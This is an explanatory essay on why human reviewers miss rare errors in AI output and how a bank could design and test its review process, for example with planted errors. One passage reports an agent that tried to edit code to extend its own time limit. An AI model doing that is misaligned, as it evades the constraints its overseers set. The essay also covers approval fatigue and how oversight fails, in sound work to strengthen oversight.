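The reviewer's skill is the same in every row. In the second row she makes about 18 mistakes in 1,000 figures, while someone who accepts everything makes 20. If she kept the threshold from the first row, she would make 159 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms. So a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible will miss most errors when they are rare, even without laziness or misplaced trust.

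In the last row, a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, which offsets the rarity of errors and returns the bank's best threshold to zero. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes, a miss would have to do as much harm as wasting about eight hours, and a bad loan can easily cost the bank more than that time is worth. But the reviewer would then reject about 172 of every 1,000 figures, and only about 17 of those would be wrong. She would have to keep rejecting figures even though nine in ten of her rejections were mistaken, and the senior analyst who receives them might well ask her to reject fewer.

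At the error rates for clinical summaries, a reader with a d′ of 2 who weighed misses and false alarms equally would catch about 14% of the inventions and 25% of the omissions. In practice she would probably catch fewer omissions than that, because nothing in the summary marks where something is missing.

By the same calculation, the most accurate policy for students with a d′ of 2 at 10% prevalence would miss 54% of the cancerous cells, close to the 51% they did miss. Their actual d′ may have been different, but missing half of the rare cells doesn't in itself show that they judged badly. They were following a policy that weights misses and false alarms equally, which suits an exam but not a hospital.

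### Can a group of reviewers make up for it?

Epping and colleagues also combined the students' answers by majority vote, seven to an image. In most conditions the vote was more accurate than a single student. At 10% prevalence, it missed more cancerous cells than a single student did. If each of three people misses a target with probability m, independently of the others, the majority misses it with probability

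m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

This is greater than m whenever m is above one half. With m at 51.1%, the majority misses 51.6%, and larger groups do worse.

The voting rule is part of the problem, because a majority vote preserves the reviewers' high threshold for rejecting a figure. Letting any one reviewer reject a figure would lower that threshold. If the bank did this with two such reviewers, they would miss only about 26% of the errors, provided their misses were independent, but they would also raise more false alarms.

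Epping and colleagues' later field experiment, with users of a medical image-labelling platform, suggests that people notice more than their yes-or-no answers reveal. Some users answered yes or no to whether a cell was cancerous, while others gave the probability that it was. When 20% of the cells in the images with known answers were cancerous, as in the other images, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The researchers corrected the other users' probabilities for each person's usual bias and for the group's, and averaged them in groups of nine. This cut the misses to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%. Users had rated many cancerous cells as unlikely to be cancerous but still found them more suspicious than healthy cells, so the correction could classify them correctly.

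The bank can't count on the same recovery, because these users looked at every cell they judged. A reviewer who never opened the annual report has no suspicion about the figure that someone else could correct.

### Rare errors and the decision not to look

When checking takes effort, rarity can lower the catch rate more directly, because each check is less likely to find anything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with a language model instead of a human reviewer. The model reviewed drafts written by another AI and could look up the relevant company statements one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. Checking every line was therefore worthwhile only if the stated error rate was above 4.5%.

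The reviewer checked more as the error rate rose. In nearly every review it looked up either everything or nothing, and it switched from nothing to everything near the break-even rate, the error rate above which checking was worthwhile. The bank's 2% error rate is well below that. In one of the experiments, the reviewer fixed the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it hadn't looked up such a line.

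The paper states explicitly that its result is not direct evidence about people, and people don't always fit it. Some of Yazan's participants opened web pages for every question, whether or not it was worthwhile, and some students in the spacecraft simulation opened every reading they needed and still missed the fault. But a human reviewer has the same incentive, and telling her to lower her threshold won't help with figures she has decided not to look up.

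### Long sessions and repeated approvals

Reviewers with many outputs to check face both time pressure and rare errors. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files, may ask its user for permission dozens of times in a session, and nearly all the requests are harmless. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests, and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure.

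The most detailed figures come from a developer, Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before it starts work.

An approval rate of 97% shows little by itself, because a perfect reviewer could approve that many requests if fewer than 3% were dangerous. The gap between plans and single requests suggests that people read plans more carefully, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring another way to do the job.

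Anthropic commissioned a test with a seeded error, in which a research vendor recorded 1,053 paid testers as they worked on coding tasks with an AI agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in the session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

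The fall from 17% to 5% looks like the effect of a long session, but the announcement does not state whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous request appeared. If it did not, people who click quickly may have got through more requests before the dangerous one. The testers also worked in a practice environment where nothing of theirs was at risk, so they may have been less careful than with their own files.

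Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier that automatically blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was introducing the classifier to replace most permission requests, and it gives no false alarm rate for either the classifier or the testers in this experiment. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5%). A person reviewing only the commands the classifier had approved would therefore have raised the total catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. As with two human reviewers, the errors that the first check misses are often harder for the second to catch.

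Some users stop reviewing requests altogether. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reading every request would therefore not always help. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

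Changes over months are harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. When the researchers pooled the reviews and split them into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time, approval rose from 27.9% in the group with the least experience to 42.4% in the group with the most. This larger increase may partly reflect differences in who was reviewing, if the last group came mostly from the busiest people.

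In the same repositories, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The average number of comments on specific lines of the agents' code fell by 22%, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were inspecting the agents' code less.

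It could also mean that the code was improving. Developers updated the agents during the year, and a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less even if she reads just as closely. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. The study also used no seeded errors, so it can't distinguish growing carelessness from justified trust.

Experience may also change how people supervise an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Their high approval rate understates how much they supervise, because they watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. The bank's reviewer can't step in later, because any figure she accepts goes straight into the loan decision.

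## Do warnings, explanations, training or deciding first help reviewers catch errors?

If the bank's reviewer misses too many errors, the bank could warn her that the system makes mistakes, have the system explain its answers, or train her. It could also make her decide before she sees the system's figure, or hold her responsible for the errors she lets through. Each of these might help her tell wrong figures from correct ones, or might only make her reject more figures.

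### Warnings

Warnings are easy to give, but they aren't enough to prevent errors. Students in Skitka's and Lyell's experiments still made many after being warned. Those experiments had no unwarned group, so they don't show whether warnings reduce errors.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, compared people with and without a warning in three experiments. Participants judged whether each invented tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. The more common colour determined whether an imaginary patient had a disease. An AI's label appeared above each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

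In the first experiment, with 175 students, the warned group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the second and third, with 198 and 243 online participants, the warned groups read a general statement that AI systems make mistakes and can be biased. The false alarm rates below come from samples with the opposite mix of colours, where the AI was right and the difference between the colours was just as small.

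| Experiment | Catch rate, no warning | Catch rate, warning | False alarm rate, no warning | False alarm rate, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71% | 87% | 5% | 7% |
| Second | 70% | 83% | 6% | 6% |
| Third | 65% | 68% | 3% | 5% |

In the first two experiments, warned people caught more errors and raised hardly any more false alarms, so they had become better at detecting errors. The third experiment repeated the second with an extra control group, and the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. The average gain across the three experiments is about 10 percentage points, but the bank couldn't rely on it.

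The task also suited warnings unusually well. In the third experiment, people working without AI misclassified only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong, so almost anyone who looked carefully could see the answer. A warning may have been enough to prompt a careful look. But a warning could not have taught Beck's annotators the rules they needed, and it doesn't reduce the time it takes to open an annual report.

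Most people knew without a warning that the AI made mistakes, but they could still miss individual errors. Unwarned students in the first experiment estimated its error rate at 22%, compared with a true rate of 17%. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned group said afterwards that they had noticed errors, but the group still followed about a third of the wrong labels.

Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. Their evidence for this wording is weak. A third group of students, who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, caught 80% of the errors. The two wordings did not differ significantly in effect, even in the half of the AI-assisted task where the error warning worked best (p = 0.997).

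People also kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off. In the second experiment, unwarned people working alone misclassified about 28% of the samples with the critical mix, compared with 14% of the warned group. In the third, the figures were 24% and 15%, which was not a significant difference. The researchers still credit the warning, because the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. Comparing warned and unwarned people directly is a better test than this indirect argument.

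### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer if she can compare its steps with the evidence and find the wrong one. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), before their experiment on deferral. Clinicians assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure for the same three conditions as in the deferral experiment. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI, the next six with an AI's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague.

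Clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, and adding explanations did not prevent the drop. As in the later experiment, the unaided cases always came first, so tiredness or practice may have slightly affected the comparison.

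Explanations may add little even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% of the time with an AI's prediction. Highlighting the parts of the scan that influenced the prediction raised this to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

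A language model's output can include a written explanation, which a doctor can compare with what she knows. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists and 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis.

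Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses suggest a different explanation.

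| What radiologists saw | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Followed a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 91–94% |

(The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, the figures refer to its first diagnosis.)

Radiologists followed the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often with its reasoning as without it. They followed right diagnoses more often with the reasoning, so it seems to have reduced under-reliance without helping them catch errors. The AI was also right slightly more often in this format, in 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15. The reasoning still had an advantage in one regression that adjusted for this difference. The advantage was not significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was equally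 right or wrong in every format, but this excluded cases where the format may have mattered most.

Doctors did much worse with the list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it. The comparison is rough, because the AI was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not all of those cases were the same. Even so, the bank should be wary of giving its reviewer a list of possible debt figures. If the right one is missing, she may choose the most plausible of the others without opening the report.

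These results fit the earlier evidence that explanations make both right and wrong answers more persuasive. Explanations might therefore help an organisation whose reviewers reject too much good output, but they are a poor way to raise a low catch rate. They also take time to read, as the step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, about three times the length of the plain answers.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

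The best-known support for cognitive forcing comes from *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the scored questions it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

Some workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, workers either chose first and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well workers identified the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

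| Design | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | – |
| AI's suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right choices, though people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The forcing row combines all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment is good evidence that making people stop and think helps, but only limited evidence that deciding first in particular does.

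Forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. The published averages imply that they chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing. This offset most of the gain when the AI was wrong, so accuracy over all questions was nearly identical, at 56% without forcing and 57% with it.

Some of the improvement seems to be better detection. If every departure from the AI's choice counts as a rejection, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, although this estimate is rough and both values are very low. Stronger evidence comes from what people chose after rejecting a wrong suggestion. They picked the right ingredient less than a quarter of the time if they had seen the suggestion immediately, compared with about half the time under forcing. If forcing had only made people more likely to reject suggestions, their alternatives would not have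 improved so much.

The same changes would look less attractive at the bank's error rate of 20 errors in 1,000 figures. Reviewers would catch about three more errors by rejecting 16 percentage points more of the wrong figures, but they would also raise 49 more false alarms by rejecting 5 points more of the right ones.

Workers also found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a bank that chose its review software by asking reviewers what they liked could easily choose badly. Buçinca and colleagues add that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking when the measure was choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. For identifying the ingredient alone, everyone else gained almost as much (from 9% to 26%) as those who enjoy such thinking (from 8% to 29%).

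### Deciding first as the AI gets worse

A newer trial tested deciding first by itself and found no overall benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They all read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

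Half of the participants saw the AI's answer just before they heard each sound. The others heard the sound and classified it first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so accuracy in that block equals the catch rate. People who saw the AI's answer first caught 64.6% of the errors, compared with 52.1% for people who judged first.

This difference could be due to chance. Schlicker and colleagues do not report an interval for it, but their standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27 percentage points. They report that the difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but this does not test the last block alone. Averaged over all 40 sounds, the groups performed about equally, so people who judged first probably did slightly better on the earlier sounds.

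Each recording came with two visual displays of the sound. In the last block, the researchers also took these displays from a different recording, to give participants another sign that the system had failed. But a doctor who hears a murmur and sees a display without one has reason to doubt her own judgement as well as the AI's. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the mismatched displays from that of the AI's wrong answers.

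The trial therefore gives only weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that having one's own answer is not enough to prevent being misled by the AI. The unaided accuracy of people who judged first did not decline significantly over the session, but after seeing the AI's wrong answers they were less accurate than they had been alone. Like Chanda's physicians, they sometimes gave up correct answers.

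Participants' confidence in their first answers also fell, even though those answers were not getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the stated 96% accuracy led people to question themselves instead of the AI. Judging first may have encouraged this, because each wrong AI answer contradicted a judgement they had just made, but that is a guess. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

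The two experiments' results may differ because deciding first mainly helps people who would otherwise not examine the evidence. The online workers could accept a suggestion without studying the photograph. In the heart-sound trial, the recording played for everyone before they answered, so requiring them to decide first could make less difference. Swaroop's experiment fits this explanation, since deciding first reduced over-reliance when people were short of time and most tempted to skip the reasoning.

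The bank's reviewer is more like the online workers, because she can accept a figure without opening the annual report. A rule that she enter her own figure first would require her to open it. A computer could then compare the two figures, so spotting a difference would not depend on her attention. The rule could even help with the missing guarantee if she had to record any guarantees before seeing the system's empty field.

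To decide first, the reviewer would have to do all the reading that the system was supposed to save her. At three minutes a figure, 1,000 figures take 50 hours, and if 20 are wrong, each error she catches takes at least two and a half hours. Deciding first can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but helped very little afterwards. And after the reviewer has worked with the system for months, her first answer may not be fully independent of it, since people in Vicente and Matute's experiments kept making the AI's mistakes when they worked without it.

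### Training with failures

An organisation can describe a system's failures to its reviewers or let them experience some in training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared these approaches in a study of 24 people who operated a simulated process while doing other tasks. When something went wrong, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. In training, some participants experienced faults that triggered no alarm, while the others learned only that failures might occur.

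People who had experienced the missing alarms relied less on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors. They did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the other participants did, or make fewer commission errors. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on commission errors, but the pattern suggests that people learn to watch for the kind of failure they have experienced.

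In a 2008 experiment, also with 24 people in a process simulation, experiencing rare failures in training did make people check an aid's recommendations more thoroughly, although it didn't eliminate the problem. The aid diagnosed faults and advised on repairs, so its failures were probably closer to the ones people later had to catch. If so, the bank's reviewer would need practice with both kinds of error, because practising on forms with last year's debt would teach her to check the column but not to search the footnotes for a missing guarantee.

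The reviewer would also need to find out that the system had been wrong, because she can't learn from errors she doesn't notice, and some of the early errors in Beck's experiment went unnoticed. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early were less inclined to follow it, but they also warn that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use it. Training that consists only of failures could therefore increase false alarms.

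The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is reasonable if "prevented" means eliminated. Flawed advice still lowered the scores of Qazi's trained physicians, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training reduced the harm. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias.

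Courses about AI may also address the wrong weakness. Beck's and Dusunceli Atman's results suggest that knowing the subject helps reviewers catch errors, although neither experiment randomly assigned people to learn it. Knowing the subject should also reduce false alarms, because a correct figure is less likely to look odd to someone who does.

### Accountability

Reviewers who must answer for their decisions have a reason to spend time checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on students using an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than other students.

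Assigned accountability had no significant effect on the pilots in the experiment described earlier. Professionals may already feel responsible for what happens in a cockpit, so being held accountable would make less difference to them than to students with nothing at stake.

Accountability also has to apply to each reviewer's own checking, since Cymek's pairs made less effort when they expected to be judged only as a team. But extra effort helps only if the reviewer can find the answer, which may be why Beck's bonus had so little effect.

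If the bank penalises its reviewer only for errors that get through, she can protect herself by rejecting or escalating every doubtful figure. Also holding her responsible for false alarms would remove that incentive. But if her manager judges her by how many forms she finishes too, the time she spends opening reports still counts against her.

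## How should a review process be designed and tested?

Making one reviewer accountable can't make up for a process that gives her too many figures to check and too little time. The bank has to decide which figures people check, what information they see while checking, and how it will notice if the review stops working. The law settles few of these questions, even where it requires human review.

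### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI in some medical devices and some hiring decisions. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of it.

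Awareness is a modest aim, since Vicente and Matute's participants who noticed that an AI made errors still followed many of its wrong labels. A regulator could interpret "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring more than awareness, but the article sets no minimum catch rate and gives no method for measuring one.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Two people who look at the same suggested match may still make the same mistake.

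Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The bank's system probably falls outside the high-risk category, which covers credit checks on individuals but not on companies.

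The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device unless it meets all four of its criteria for an exception. The first is that the software does not analyse medical images, so the AI systems that read X-rays in the experiments described earlier would count as devices. The fourth is that the software is intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

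In guidance of 6 January 2026, the FDA moved its reference to automation bias to this fourth criterion, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with only one journal article, from 2004. This criticism of the citation is fair, but newer experiments provide better evidence for the concern.

The FDA replaced that guidance on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under the current version, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, another law firm's summary of the FDA's position, also links automation bias to time-sensitive decisions. Swaroop's experiment supports that link, since people followed more of an AI's faulty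 advice when they saw a clock.

The guidance also recommends that software describe in plain language how its developers built and tested it, and flag missing or unexpected patient data. These measures make a review possible but don't ensure that anyone does it properly. For example, students in Lyell's study missed many dangerous medicines even though they could open a drug reference with one click.

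Cooley explains that in 2022 the FDA wanted software to offer more than one recommendation, but it now accepts a single one if only one is clinically appropriate. This change seems reasonable, because radiologists in Spitzer's study followed the AI's wrong diagnoses more often when it listed five possibilities than when it gave one.

### Can a human-review rule do harm?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. He said people often can't provide the oversight these rules require, but the promise of a human check makes a bad system easier to adopt and shifts the blame for its errors. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite Green on the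 possibility that some oversight is beyond human ability, and warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

The experiments support Green's claim that people often fail at oversight. They can't test his claim that oversight rules encourage organisations to adopt bad systems, but this could plausibly happen at the bank. If a reviewer accepts everything, the bank can still tell its auditors that a person approved every figure, even though she catches no errors.

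AI agents make oversight harder because they turn a goal into a plan and then act on it, and they can go wrong at either step. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) studied this in a computational biology laboratory. It also describes a case from Sakana AI, which tested an agent that had to finish its experiments within a time limit. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A reviewer who saw only the final results might not notice this.

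Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what an agent can do, can observe what it is doing, and have real control over it. Without these, a user becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight, and to assign oversight only to people with enough time, training, authority and expertise.

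Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who rely on AI for long periods lose the skills and attention they need to supervise it. This decline could also affect the AI, because developers often train systems on users' approvals. If the bank trains its system on every accepted figure as though it were correct, the training data will include last year's 41.8 million as a correct answer.

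The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence that people miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' own accounts and on what they call initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. They acknowledge the objection that the effects may be modest and that people may adapt. But even without a loss of skill, the feedback loop would occur whenever a system learns from approvals that nobody checked.

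Human review can still add a great deal when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did better with patients' clinical histories, which the AI didn't have. At the bank, a loan officer may know that a company borrowed another 20 million after it published its annual report. Checking the form against the report would not reveal that loan.

This is a good reason to keep people involved, but not to have them approve every figure. The bank should ask the loan officer what she knows that isn't in the report. If her only evidence is the page the AI has already read, she adds less as the AI improves, and the bank can better use her time on selected checks.

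### A process for 1,000 figures a day

Suppose the bank's system fills in 50 forms a day with 20 fields each, and 20 of these 1,000 figures are wrong. An ordinary check takes three minutes, so checking everything would take at least 50 hours a day. The process described here checks about a third of the figures. Some of its features are based on experiments and others on judgement.

| Design choice | What it rests on |
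|---|---|
| Check the most important fields on every form | Judgement about which errors cost most |
| Check every flagged figure | Experiments, but only if the flags cover enough of the errors |
| Check a random sample of the rest | Statistical reasoning |
| Have reviewers enter important figures before seeing the AI's | Experiments with mixed results |
| Show the whole source table beside the AI's figure | Judgement |
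| Hide the AI's answer from the second reviewer at first | One experiment, and reasoning about shared mistakes |
| Limit checking to five hours a day per person | Judgement, though experiments support avoiding time pressure |
| Plant errors every day | Statistical reasoning and practice in airports |

Someone always checks four fields on each form, including total debt and guarantees, because they strongly affect the loan decision. On an average day, these 200 figures contain four errors and the other 800 contain 16. The system flags 80 of those 800 figures, including 10 of the 16 errors. The bank has to measure the share of errors that it flags using the system's own mistakes. The remaining six errors are among the 720 unflagged figures. Reviewers check all the flagged figures and a random 60 of the unflagged ones.

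Checking the guarantee field takes ten minutes, because the reviewer has to search the notes to the accounts even if the system left the field empty. If every check has an 80% chance of revealing an error, the results are:

| Figures checked | Number | Minutes | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | 50 | 500 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Other important fields | 150 | 450 | 3 | 2.4 |
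| Flagged figures | 80 | 240 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Random sample | 60 | 180 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 340 | 1,370 | 14.5 | 11.6 |

The review catches about 12 of the 20 errors, compared with about five if reviewers checked the same number of figures at random. More than eight errors still get through, though on average fewer than one of them is in an important field. If that is too many, the bank has to pay for more checks or get a better system.

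The random sample is the only check on figures that the system is confident about and the bank considers minor, but it catches so few errors that a manager looking for savings might cut it first. Over a month of 21 working days, the sample covers 1,260 figures, and reviewers would expect to find about eight errors. Finding 20 would be strong evidence that the system had got worse or that its flags were missing errors they used to catch.

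The checks take nearly 23 hours a day. If each person spends no more than five hours on them, the bank needs five reviewers. On a day with 70 forms instead of 50, the same checks would take 32 hours, but the five reviewers have only 25. The bank should then delay some loans or bring in more people instead of expecting the reviewers to work faster.

### Who sees the AI's answer, and when?

For the important fields, the reviewer enters her own figure from the annual report before the form shows the AI's, and the software compares the two. This kind of cognitive forcing had mixed results in experiments, but here it at least makes her open the report.

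For flagged and sampled figures, the reviewer sees the AI's answer next to the whole table from the report, including its headings. This is faster but gives her less protection from a plausible wrong answer. The bank could try both methods on random halves of these figures and compare the share of errors caught, which would be more informative than experiments on carbohydrates or heart sounds.

If the reviewers wrongly dispute 5% of the correct figures they check, they will disagree with the AI on about 28 figures a day, of which about 12 will be real errors and 16 will be false alarms. If they sent all 28 to the senior analyst and each took 15 minutes, the analyst would spend seven hours a day on them.

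Most disagreements don't need a second opinion. If the AI plainly copied last year's debt, the reviewer can correct the figure herself. She should escalate a figure if the report supports two readings, if she can't find the source, or if her correction would change the loan decision. These triggers are a matter of judgement, and the bank should adjust them after seeing which cases the analyst decides differently.

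Suppose the triggers produce an average of 11 escalations a day, arriving at random. An analyst with three hours can handle 12, but more than 12 will arrive on about three days in ten. With four hours, she can handle 16, and more than that will arrive on only about one day in twenty. When her queue is full, the form should wait. If the reviewer decides instead, the hardest cases will get the least scrutiny on the busiest days.

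The analyst first sees the report and the question without the AI's figure or the reviewer's, so neither can mislead her the way wrong predictions misled people in Bondi and colleagues' experiment. After recording her own answer, she can see the other two and find out why the answers differ.

### Fictitious weapons in airport luggage

The bank's reviewers could complete every step of this process while paying less and less attention to the figures. Airports face a similar problem, since a screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag.

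The screener doesn't know which bags contain an inserted threat. If she marks an image with an inserted threat as suspicious, the software displays a message that the threat was fictitious and removes it so she can look at the real bag. If she lets the bag through, the software displays a message that she missed a threat. It records each result, so the airport can measure the catch rate under ordinary working conditions. If she marks a bag without an inserted threat, the usual search follows.

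These records can reveal problems that a yearly examination would miss. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used fictitious threats to study airport screeners over four months and found that the screeners missed more of them during long shifts with many bags. The researchers did not assign screeners to shifts at random, so something else about the busy shifts could have contributed. The finding still gives an airport a good reason to test whether shorter shifts raise the catch rate.

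Regularly inserting threats might also improve detection directly, because screeners who see more targets have more reason to expect one. The field experiment by Epping and colleagues is consistent with this, though its users also raised more false alarms. At an airport, each false alarm can mean an unnecessary search and a longer queue.

Threat image projection has other drawbacks. Every inserted image takes some of the screener's time, and the airport has to keep adding realistic new images or screeners may learn to recognize the inserted ones. Even if the images are good, an airport can hardly ever check whether screeners catch real threats as often as fictitious ones, because real threats are so rare.

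Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same technique for AI agents and call the planted errors "canaries". They treat a missed canary as direct evidence that the overseer's judgement has declined. But one miss is weak evidence, because a reviewer with a steady catch rate of 80% misses one seed in five on average. The bank needs enough seeds to distinguish a decline from ordinary misses.

### How many seeds does the bank need?

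If the bank expects a catch rate of p and wants to know it to within a margin of e, the number of seeds it needs is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Estimating a catch rate of 80% with a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 62 seeded errors (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01). A margin of 5 points takes about 246, because halving the margin requires four times as many seeds. The formula is a close approximation here. If reviewers caught 50 of 62 seeds, the Wilson interval would run from about 69% to 89%.

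From 62 seeds of one type, the bank would learn little about how well reviewers catch other types. Each working day, it could plant three errors: a figure from the wrong column, an error that takes knowledge of accounting rules to spot, and a missing guarantee. This gives about 63 seeds a month, enough to estimate an overall catch rate, and about 62 of each type every quarter. The bank plants them only among figures that reviewers have to check, since seeds elsewhere wouldn't measure their checking.

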